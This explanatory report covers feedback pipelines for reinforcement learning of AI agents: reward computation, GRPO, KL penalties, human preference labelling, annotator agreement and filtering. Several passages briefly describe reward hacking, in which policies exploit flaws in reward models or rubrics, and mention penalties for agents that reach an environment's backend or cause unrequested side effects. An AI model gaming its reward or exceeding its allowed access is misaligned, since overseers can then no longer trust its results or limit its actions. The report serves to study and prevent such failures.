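# Reliable Feedback for Training AI Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human and AI Judgments

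## What is a feedback pipeline, and what makes one reliable?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system attempts a task and receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more frequent. In a board game, the score comes from the rules, which determine who won. But for most of the work people now want from AI systems, such as fixing code or writing a research report, a person or an automated judge has to evaluate the attempt before it can be scored. A feedback pipeline is the full process that produces these judgments and uses them for training.

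The systems this report covers start as foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data, mostly text, and then adapt to particular uses. An agent is such a model working over several steps. It calls tools, runs code or uses a web browser, reads the results, and continues. During training, the model is called the policy, a term for a rule that picks the next output or action in a given situation. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, including the agent's actions and the environment's responses, and the reward is the number that training tries to increase. For a chatbot that answers one question, the trajectory is just a prompt and a reply. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that many methods simplify the problem to this case, which matters when applying their results to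 agents.

### The loop, stage by stage

Suppose a company wants an agent that repairs bugs in software. It first needs to choose tasks that the current model solves some of the time, for a reason given in the arithmetic below. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on two open models from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes, for example, how a "teacher" model wrote analyst-style questions about companies' financial filings. The developers then used repeated voting among sampled answers to remove questions that had no good answer, and sorted the rest by measured difficulty.

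Next, the policy attempts each task several times. Sampling from a language model is random, so eight attempts at the same bug give eight different trajectories. These trajectories are on-policy data, meaning they come from the current version of the model or a closely related one. A feedback source then judges them.

Single judgments are noisy, so a careful pipeline checks and combines them before using them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, describes one way to do this. The developers asked an AI judge four times which of two answers was more helpful, randomly changing which answer came first, and averaged the four judgments. They kept a pair only if the two answers' scores differed by more than one point, and they balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers across the final dataset of 66,000 pairs.

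The pipeline now has to produce one number per attempt. Sometimes this takes no work: a repair that passes its tests gets 1, any other gets 0. Where the judgments are comparisons, developers usually train a reward model, a second model that predicts how a new output would fare. Where the judge has graded an output against a rubric, that is, a written list of criteria, a weighted average will do. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, computes

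$$R_{\text{rubric}} = \frac{\sum_r w_r s_r}{\sum_r w_r},$$

where $s_r$ is the score on criterion $r$ and $w_r$ its weight.

Training then updates the policy, and the loop starts again. This repetition matters because the updated policy makes different attempts, with different faults, from those already judged.

In its guide to training agents, NVIDIA recommends testing the reward function before training. Developers run it on 50 to 100 outputs, read the scores by hand, and fix the function if the scores don't match their own judgment. This takes about an afternoon, which is very little compared with a training run.

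### People, AI judges and programmatic checks

People are the natural choice for judging outputs when quality depends on taste or tact. If an agent drafts two replies to an angry customer, a labeller (a person who judges outputs for training data) can say which one would calm the customer, even though nobody could write a rule for choosing between them. The result is a preference label, a record of which of two outputs for the same prompt the labeller judged better.

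An AI judge is a language model that compares or scores outputs. It suits outputs that are too long and too numerous for people to read but that can be graded point by point. For example, a judge can check whether a five-page report on battery prices gives figures for the last three years, names its sources and explains why prices fell. It can check thousands of such reports overnight. The drawback, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), is that this approach depends strongly on the quality of the judge.

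A programmatic check is code that decides whether an attempt succeeded. For the bug-fixing agent it is the test suite, and for a mathematics problem it is a comparison with the known answer. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes the trade-off between the older options: preference-based reward models apply almost anywhere but can be opaque, while programmatic rewards are dependable but need an outcome that a machine can check. A suite of deterministic tests is dependable in that it gives the same result each time on the same code, but it covers only what its writer thought to test.

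### Turning rewards into an update

Once each attempt has a reward, training uses it to update the model's parameters. *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's online textbook, simplifies this update to the product of two quantities: the direction to move the parameters to make an action more likely, and a score for how good the action was. A positive score raises the action's probability and a negative score lowers it.

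Maximising the expected reward and nothing else is risky. A learned reward is an approximation, and the policy can drift towards outputs that score well only because of its flaws. The standard remedy is to charge the policy for drifting. In slightly different notation from that of Liu and colleagues, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

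Here $x$ is a task, $y$ an output, $r$ the reward and $\pi$ the policy. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

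The penalty is zero when the two models give every output the same probability, and it grows as the policy concentrates on outputs that the reference model would rarely produce. If an output is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 2.3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty lowers that output's reward by about 0.23.

There remains the score for "how good the action was". A reward of 0.6 is good news on a task where the policy usually gets 0.2 and bad news where it usually gets 0.9, so the algorithm needs a baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind most early work on language models, trains an additional model, typically of similar size to the policy, to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier report from DeepSeek-AI, introduced a cheaper alternative, group-relative policy optimisation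 (GRPO). It samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same task and scores each against the others:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

$A_i$ is the advantage of attempt $i$. In the basic version, every token (a word or piece of a word) in the attempt receives this same value. The algorithm also limits how far one update can move the policy.

Take the bug-fixing agent with eight attempts, of which the second and the fifth pass the tests. The rewards are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, and their mean is 0.25. Each pass lies 0.75 above the mean and each failure 0.25 below it, so the variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The two passing attempts get an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and the six failing ones get −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The advantages add up to zero, apart from rounding. The same calculation for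 other outcomes gives:

| Passes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The policy then learns nothing about the task from the group, so developers look for tasks of medium difficulty.

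The table also shows the effect of a mistaken judgment. Suppose the tests wrongly accept the third attempt, a false positive. The group moves from the row with two passes to the row with three, which changes the values for the whole group. The bad repair goes from −0.58 to +1.29, so training now encourages it, and the two genuine repairs fall from +1.73 to +1.29. A false negative, the rejection of good work, has the reverse effect.

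Dividing by the standard deviation is disputed. It multiplies the differences by 3.0 in a group with one pass and by 2.0 in a group with four, so tasks the agent nearly always fails or nearly always solves gain weight. Lambert reports in the 2025 version of the textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that some researchers propose leaving the division out, but he adds that a rare success on a hard task, arguably the most informative event in training, then counts for less.

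The use of the KL penalty varies too. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ at 0.04 and sampled 64 attempts per question. *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and 16 attempts, and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, drops the penalty. A plausible reason for weakening or dropping the penalty is that these later runs on mathematics relied on programmatic checks, which have fewer flaws for a drifting policy to exploit than a learned reward model has.

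### From video clips to tool-using agents

The modern line of work goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The researchers chose comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to give consistent absolute scores. While people compared clips, the agent kept acting and learning from a predicted reward, and the reward predictor was continually trained on their choices. The training used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the odds of preferring one clip over the other. With 900 comparisons, which the researchers supplied themselves in under an hour, a one-legged simulated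 robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour that would be hard to specify in a hand-written reward function.

The same experiments also showed a problem with collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. When the researchers did this, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and the rallies went on indefinitely. The predictor had captured only part of the goal, and the agent maximised that part. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback throughout training.

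*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the researchers used PPO with a KL penalty to train the language model to score well on the reward model. These three steps became the standard recipe. Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

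Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so a language model can provide some of the labels instead. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), people still judged which answers were more helpful, but a language model judged which were less harmful. Both kinds of label trained the same preference model.

Reasoning models made programmatic rewards more prominent. The reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model in *DeepSeek-R1*, was the equally weighted sum of two checks, one for a correct answer and one for the required format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The developers didn't use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. But tests and answer keys don't cover writing or conversation, so the developers used reward models for general requests when training the finished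 R1. They limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage because longer exposure risked reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward to score higher without doing the task better.

Pipelines for agents now combine all of these. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) used them in sequence, starting with programmatic rewards across many environments at once, then long software-engineering tasks, and then human feedback to improve how the model interacts with users. NVIDIA reports that the first stage used 21 verifiers and 37 datasets and produced about 1.2 million attempts. The report on the successor, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, describes a joint stage in which a router sends each attempt to the check or reward model for its task.

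A single reward can also mix several signals. In *DEEPRUBRIC* the rubric score carries the most weight, but format, citation quality and sufficient use of search also count. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) rewards a tool-using agent with the share $c$ of required criteria it met, minus deductions for forbidden content. If the agent causes an unrequested side effect, the reward becomes $0.25c - 0.25$, so even an attempt that meets every criterion scores zero. Trying to reach the environment's backend scores a flat −0.25. Each of these terms addresses a problem that somebody foresaw, but NVIDIA warns that too many intermediate rewards can teach a model to satisfy the checklist instead of doing the task.

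### Three tests of a feedback signal

In everyday speech, "reliable" covers several properties, and in practice feedback can have some without the others. In the narrow sense, reliability is how far repeated judgments of the same item agree, whether they come from different people or from one judge asked twice. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random between two options.

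Validity is how far a judgment measures the quality it is meant to measure, and high reliability does not guarantee it. The InstructGPT labellers had not written most of the prompts they judged, and the researchers acknowledged that a labeller might misunderstand what the user had wanted. Labellers who all misread a prompt in the same way would agree perfectly. This problem is easier to overlook with AI judges. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) observes that an AI labeller gives consistent feedback, and that if the principles behind the feedback are flawed, it will instil the flaws just as consistently. Poor reliability does limit validity, because verdicts that vary at random cannot track quality closely, although averaging many of them helps.

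Robustness is how far a judgment stays valid when a model is trained to score well on it. It can't be measured on a sample of ordinary outputs, because training steers the model toward unusual ones. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a case in which AI judges using the rubric preferred the trained model to the one it started from, while AI judges without the rubric preferred the starting model. Replacing the training judge with a stronger one did not remove the disagreement. The rubric itself had evidently stopped matching what the judges without it considered quality.

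A signal can pass the first test and fail the other two, as one reward in *DeepSeek-R1* shows. The model tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning, so the developers added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This reward is perfectly reliable because recounting the words gives the same number. But it has no validity as a measure of whether the reasoning is correct, because fluent nonsense in one language gets full marks, and a policy trained on it alone would have no incentive to produce anything better. DeepSeek-AI used it only alongside other rewards, to make the text readable, and accepted a slight drop in the model's performance.

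## How are human preference labels collected and checked?

Developers often buy human preference labels from data vendors, companies that recruit labellers and manage their work. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes this as one of the most opaque parts of the pipeline. He reports that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model had released all its human preference data along with its collection methods. The largest recent public datasets are NVIDIA's HelpSteer series, whose accompanying papers describe the labelling in detail.

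### One batch, from contract to training

In Lambert's example of a small contract, the buyer pays about $500,000 and receives labels every week for six weeks. Before the contract starts, the buyer and the vendor agree on written instructions. The buyer also prepares its training code and evaluations, because it must find out quickly whether each week's labels help. Vendors schedule mathematics and coding labellers weeks ahead, so a buyer whose model is late can't simply postpone the work.

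The buyer then needs prompts. Ouyang and colleagues took most of theirs from customers trying earlier versions of InstructGPT. They removed near-duplicates, allowed at most 200 prompts per user, and filtered personal details out of the training set. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) sorted prompts shared by ChatGPT users into about 1,000 topics and drew evenly from each to keep the sample varied. They left out programming prompts because their labellers lacked coding expertise. A developer can also choose the pairs whose labels are expected to add the most information, using methods listed in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

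Next, a model produces two or more outputs for each prompt. Lambert advises collecting them on-policy, meaning from the model being trained, because each family of models has its own patterns and the labels should cover the patterns that will appear in training. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did this by giving labellers an updated model about once a week for five weeks, which yielded 22,000 comparisons (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A public dataset can't be updated to match each developer's model. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected comparisons between outputs of 17 models for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, so most developers who download the labels are not getting on-policy data.

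The instructions largely determine what a label means. InstructGPT's labellers prioritised helpfulness when judging training outputs but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, so the same pair of outputs could get opposite labels at the two stages. For borderline cases, the evaluation guide told labellers to ask themselves which output they would rather get from a customer assistant. The HelpSteer3-Preference guide tells labellers to skip many kinds of prompts, including requests for medical or legal advice and questions about events after July 2024. Bai and colleagues gave hardly any definitions and let labellers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, hoping that many varied judgments would be as useful as a smaller, more heavily checked set.

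The first weeks of label collection go mostly to calibration. In the HelpSteer2 project, the researchers and the vendor had to decide whether coherence ratings should consider earlier turns of the conversation, and how to rate helpfulness when the prompt was unclear. Labels collected before such a clarification mix two readings of the instructions. Lambert expects buyers to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones.

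Developers hope the new labels will visibly improve the model by week four or five, but this doesn't always happen. A team new to the work may spend the last weeks paying for comparisons between outputs of a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on labels that were never used for a final model. He also says vendors have repeatedly failed to deliver what they had contracted for until the customer threatened legal or financial action.

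### Recruiting and screening labellers

Ouyang and colleagues tested candidate labellers by having them flag sensitive text and rank model outputs, then comparing the answers with the researchers' own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement and a grade of 6. The benefit of this screening is unclear, because the screened group agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a second group hired from the same vendors without the test. The two groups may not have judged equally hard outputs, but these figures don't show that screening raised agreement.

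Bai and colleagues checked crowdworkers' writing rather than their labels. They guessed that people who wrote well and led the AI into interesting discussions would also be better judges, and writing was easier to check. About 20 people had produced some 80% of the early data, so the researchers could assess each of them by hand. When the researchers later labelled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

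HelpSteer3-Preference used qualifications to select its labellers, more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions. Those labelling science prompts needed a relevant degree, those labelling code needed experience as software engineers, and those working in other languages needed to be fluent in them. More recently, vendors have automated the entry interview. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes video assessments in which an AI avatar analyses a candidate's speech patterns as well as the answers. Mercor, one of these vendors, claims to accept 1% to 2% of applicants. Such a low rate shows that many people apply, but it is weak evidence of how well the successful ones judge outputs.

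### Forms of judgment

In Bai and colleagues' interface, labellers chat with an assistant, see two possible replies at each turn, and mark which is better and by how much. Other projects ask labellers for less information, or for a different kind.

| Form | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two outputs | Quick, and easier to do consistently than scoring | No record of the size of the gap, or of whether both outputs are bad |
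| Graded preference, for example on five or eight points | Separates clear wins from near-ties | Groups of labellers may use the scale differently |
| Score for a single output | Shows absolute quality and allows comparison across prompts | Coarse, so a better and a worse output can get the same score |
| Written comment | Lets a reviewer check the reasoning | Slow to write and hard to turn into a reward |
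| Thumbs up or down | Comes cheaply from ordinary use | Very little information, and no second output to compare with |

Labellers tend to agree more when they compare items than when they score them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings both ways, and their comparisons agreed more closely in at least 14 of 15 combinations of painting category and quality being judged. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labellers first gave ratings from 1 to 10, but it was difficult to tell from these how well a labeller was working.

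Scores also miss small differences between outputs. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had labellers score two outputs on a five-point scale and then compare them. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, the labellers still consistently preferred one output.

Researchers disagree about whether to allow ties. A five-point scale has a tie in the middle, while an eight-point scale forces a choice. HelpSteer2-Preference ruled out ties to keep labellers from avoiding a decision and to make them look harder for differences. The objection is that a labeller with no preference will then pick at random. Of the pairs in that project that had passed an earlier filter, 22% had preference scores that averaged zero, and the researchers dropped them before training. Bai and colleagues likewise discarded comparisons in which the labeller had chosen the weakest available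 preference. Forcing a choice therefore doesn't eliminate ties. Developers can find them afterwards if they have several labels per pair, but they can't tell a tie from a real preference if they have only one label and no record of preference strength.

Ratings of preference strength can differ between vendors. In HelpSteer3-Preference, labellers from Scale AI mostly marked one output as "better", while ratings from Translated's labellers clustered around no difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its labellers to give stronger judgments, or that Translated's prompts were easier. A developer who pools the two sets can't assume that "better" means the same in both.

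Ranking several outputs at once, as in the InstructGPT project, yields more comparisons per output read. A ranking of $K$ outputs contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four outputs give 6 pairs and nine give 36. But pairs from the same ranking are closely related. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them into one dataset as if they were separate judgments, the reward model overfitted after a single pass over the data.

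When collecting labels on conversations, researchers must also choose which replies to label. Bai and colleagues collected a label at every turn, about four per conversation, and continued each conversation from the chosen reply. This provides labels on replies to follow-up questions, but it also lets the labeller's choices steer the conversation. When the project looked for harmful behaviour, labellers picked the more harmful reply each time, so conversations got steadily worse. The researchers later thought this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. HelpSteer3-Preference avoids the problem by collecting a label only on the last reply. Lambert also relays a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote the prompt should judge the answers, since people may reward agreement with their own views. Having a second person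 judge would help, but it makes live conversations impractical.

HelpSteer2-Preference compared the formats by training reward models on the same outputs and testing them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers. The model trained on helpfulness scores reached 93.0%, the one trained on plain choices 91.5%, and the one trained on choices weighted by strength of preference 92.7%. A model that used both scores and weighted choices reached 93.7%, while one trained to write out the labellers' reasons before choosing reached only 88.1%. In this test, the choice between scores and comparisons mattered little, and recording strength of preference helped somewhat. Written reasons did not help as training data, although they remain useful for checking labellers.

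### What agreement implies

Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for the matches that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. For 73% agreement on two equally common options, roughly the InstructGPT level, kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46. A common convention calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and values above 0.80 almost perfect. The 63% that Bai and colleagues found gives 0.26, though that figure compares labellers with researchers.

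Kappa can also mislead when one answer is rare. Suppose two labellers each mark 5% of outputs as harmful and agree on 95% of all outputs. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is 0.045 / 0.095 = 0.47, about the same as for 73% agreement when both answers are equally common. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) describes a real case with average agreement of 95% but only a moderate kappa, and recommends always reporting percentage agreement alongside kappa.

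To get from agreement to accuracy takes an assumption about errors. Suppose every comparison has one right answer, and each labeller gets it wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$(1-e)^2+e^2=0.73,$$

which gives $e \approx 0.16$. A majority of three is wrong when at least two of them are, with probability $3e^2(1-e)+e^3 \approx 0.07$. Two extra labels per item would thus cut the error rate by more than half.

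But labellers also make the same mistakes. Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, since nobody expected them to check facts carefully. Suppose that on some share of items every labeller errs together, and that errors on the other items stay independent. The following error rates are all consistent with 73% agreement:

| Items on which all err together | One labeller | Majority of three | Majority of five |
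|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | 7% | 3% |
| 5% | 21% | 12% | 9% |
| 10% | 27% | 18% | 14% |
| 20% | 37% | 30% | 26% |

If labellers all make the same errors on 10% of items, adding more labellers can't bring the error rate below 10%. You can't tell from the agreement rate which row applies.

Comparing labellers with outside experts reveals the labellers' errors only if the experts don't make the same ones. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The model above predicts 78% if all errors are independent and the researchers err as often as the labellers, and 77% if everyone, including the researchers, makes the same error on 10% of items. The study's agreement rates have margins of error of two or three points, so they can't distinguish the two cases.

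The same researchers agreed with one another on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. Many of the disagreements probably came from oversights that a colleague could point out, although discussion can also spread one person's error to others.

### Discarding disagreement

The HelpSteer projects assign several labellers to each item and then filter the results. For HelpSteer2, three people scored each output, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points. Agreement on helpfulness started at a kappa of 0.465, using a version that weights disagreements by the square of the distance between two labels. Kappa rose to 0.706 with clearer instructions, at least two human reviews of each label, the removal of untrusted labellers and a rule that kept only the three most similar labels. It reached 0.791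 after outputs on which people still disagreed were removed. The vendor and the researchers excluded about half of all the labels.

HelpSteer2-Preference raised agreement between annotators from 0.489 to 0.843 by keeping only the three most similar labels for each pair and dropping pairs whose labels varied widely. Also dropping pairs whose labels averaged to zero raised agreement to 0.878.

Filtering raises these final agreement figures. If five people choose between two options, at least three must agree, so keeping the three most similar labels would produce perfect agreement even if everyone chose at random. The scales in these projects have more steps, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. The kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference also comes from filtered labels, so it doesn't show that specialists agree more than the general labellers of 2024 did. Wang and colleagues attribute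 it to the filtering as well as strict recruitment and quality control. The raw 0.489 is a better guide to how far the 2024 labellers agreed, and it is close to the 0.46 implied by InstructGPT's figures, although the two statistics are not strictly comparable.

Filtering may still produce better training data. A reward model trained on the roughly 10,000 pairs in HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench, while the same base model trained on Anthropic's much larger 2022 dataset scored 73.9%. HelpSteer2 also contains outputs from stronger models, so the difference can't all be due to filtering. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the disagreement in HelpSteer2 reflected personal preference rather than misunderstanding, and filtering for agreement removes both kinds of disagreement.

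### Catching careless and dishonest labellers

Agreement can at least reveal labellers who don't try. At the 16% error rate above, two careful labellers would match on about 73 of 100 shared comparisons. Someone who clicks at random would match a careful labeller on about 50, and someone who always picks the worse output would match only when the careful labeller errs, on about 16. This check requires enough shared comparisons, and in HelpSteer2, which had about 1,000 labellers, the same people rarely judged the same set of items.

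Hidden items with known answers can check annotators without such overlap. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of posts about well-being, three of every 30 posts came with an instruction to choose a particular label, and the researchers excluded the batch of anyone who failed two of the three. If there were four labels, someone clicking at random would pass about 16% of the time. Harder test questions catch more, but each one uses a paid judgment that doesn't go into training. The 2019 OpenAI study found that for a short training run, quality control could easily cost more than the labels.

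Repeated items test whether a person agrees with their own earlier answer. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), which collected ratings of images, combined repeats with a check for people who gave nearly the same score to everything, and excluded 16 of 145 labellers. It also removed 3,254 answers given too quickly. A failed repeat doesn't prove carelessness, since *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies 44 cases in one dataset where the same person scored an identical answer at least 15 points apart.

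A related check is to ask annotators about the same pair in both directions. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022), people stated how likely they were to prefer X to Y and, separately, Y to X. The two probabilities should add up to 1, and the researchers excluded anyone whose total exceeded 1.1. Only 29 of the 60 workers remained, even though all 60 had approval rates above 98% on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

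A person has to decide the remaining cases. In the project behind *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second labeller often reviewed the first one's work in detail, and the first could respond. This takes longer than a vote but can uncover a fact that the majority missed.

### Labellers who use AI

Most of these checks are designed to catch labellers who are lazy or confused. A labeller who pastes the task into a chatbot may pass all of them, because a language model can easily follow an instruction to pick a certain label and is likely to answer repeated items fairly consistently.

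There is now evidence that contractors use AI to do this work when training major models. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported for the news site 404 Media that multiple contractors had lost their work for doing so. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which summarises the investigation, some projects involve more than 10,000 contractors, and one worker said that colleagues used AI "all the time". Another contractor, who had worked for several companies, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output. Mercor said that its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it removes anybody it catches. These accounts come from a handful of anonymous workers and don't establish how common the practice is.

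Labellers' use of AI is difficult to detect. Guidelines for the reviewers on these projects describe AI detectors as unreliable and tell reviewers to look instead for repetitive phrasing, many em dashes and unusually fast work. The first two clues appear only in text, which is a reason to ask labellers to justify their choice between two outputs in writing, even if no reward model trains on the justification. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* banned labellers from using AI, blocked browser-based agents and flagged anybody who selected and copied the text of a post. The paper acknowledges that no protocol can rule out AI use entirely, and a labeller with a second device could get around all three measures.

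Labellers who consult the same AI model will share its errors. This raises their agreement but makes second and third opinions less valuable, as in the lower rows of the table of error rates. If three of five labellers use the same chatbot and it disagrees with the other two, a rule that keeps the three most similar labels will discard the labels from the two people who did the work themselves. The developer then pays human rates for an AI judge's labels, and kappa is still high.

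Working conditions may add to the temptation. One contractor told Bianet that a client had sharply cut the time allowed per task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over, while the project's workforce tripled. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage careful work on a platform that let them pay by the hour than on one that paid per task, although workers on the per-task platform produced data much faster.

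## Do human labels capture what people want?

A labeller who works honestly and without a chatbot's help can still produce a misleading label. Suppose a user asks for help with a complaint to a landlord. One reply is a firm letter, ready to send, and the other asks two questions before drafting anything. The labeller picks the letter. She may have skimmed both replies. She may have read them carefully but had no preference until she had to choose, then relied on the first difference she noticed. She may take "helpful" to mean "saves me time" while a colleague takes it to mean "fits my situation". Or they may agree on what "helpful" means but disagree about how forceful the letter should be. The dataset would contain the same label in all four cases, even though they need different remedies.

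| Why the label misleads | What gives it away | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Errors on easy items, implausible speed | Attention checks, pay that rewards careful work, exclusion |
| A preference made up on the spot | The same person answers differently on another day or with another wording | Narrower questions, an "unsure" option, less weight in training |
| Different readings of a criterion | Each person is consistent, but their explanations show that they judged different things | Definitions with examples, separate scores for separate qualities |
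| Disagreement about values | Differences persist once everyone reads the criterion the same way | Records of who prefers what, and an explicit decision about whose view the model should follow |

The checks in the previous section mostly catch carelessness. The other three problems also affect people who do everything the instructions ask.

### Opinions people don't have

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) argues that developers have put great effort into combining labels but very little into checking whether the labels are preferences at all. The paper draws on sixty years of survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people asked the same question months apart gave close to random answers on several political issues. Researchers call such responses non-attitudes. Results change greatly when a survey offers "I don't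 know" as an answer, which suggests that many respondents otherwise invent an opinion to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

Psychologists have found that even people who care about the question often form a preference while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. Someone may choose A over B and then give B the higher rating, so a developer who switches from comparisons to scores can get a different ranking of the same outputs. People also choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" than when told of "10% mortality", although the information is identical.

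Differences in how labellers interpret a word are harder to detect. One labeller may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each may answer consistently, so repeating the items won't reveal the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend comparing how different groups respond to the same items, or interviewing labellers about how they understood the question.

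They concede that many judgments probably rest on stable preferences, especially when one output is clearly better. If one program runs and the other crashes, Converse's survey results give little reason to doubt the label. Comparing two concrete outputs is also sometimes more direct than answering a survey question about an abstract issue. The worry applies mainly to judgments of qualities such as harm, political neutrality and emotional support.

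### Do labellers agree with themselves?

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests. A labeller's answers should stay the same over time, under different wordings of the same question, and when the two outputs swap places. They should also fit together across items that involve the same value. For the first test, the consistency of labeller $a$ is

$$\mathrm{Temp}_a=\frac{1}{|X_{\text{rep}}|}\sum_{x\in X_{\text{rep}}}\mathbf{1}\big[\,|r_a(x,t_1)-r_a(x,t_2)|\le\tau\,\big],$$

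the share of repeated items $X_{\text{rep}}$ on which the scores $r_a$ at times $t_1$ and $t_2$ differ by no more than a tolerance $\tau$, for example 15 points on a 100-point scale.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied such tests to two existing datasets, searching both for cases where the same person had judged nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, people chatted with language models and scored the replies. In *PluriHarms* (2026), labellers in the United States scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

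The 44 cases of conflicting scores for an identical answer, mentioned in the previous section, come from PRISM. In one, a labeller scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One of the 14 was a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which the same person scored 87 and 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. Four more cases suggested confusion about the task, and the last looked like a real but unsettled opinion. The researchers based these categories on their reading of the content, because nobody asked the labellers what they had been thinking. The person who scored the reply to "Hello", for example, may not have been paying attention.

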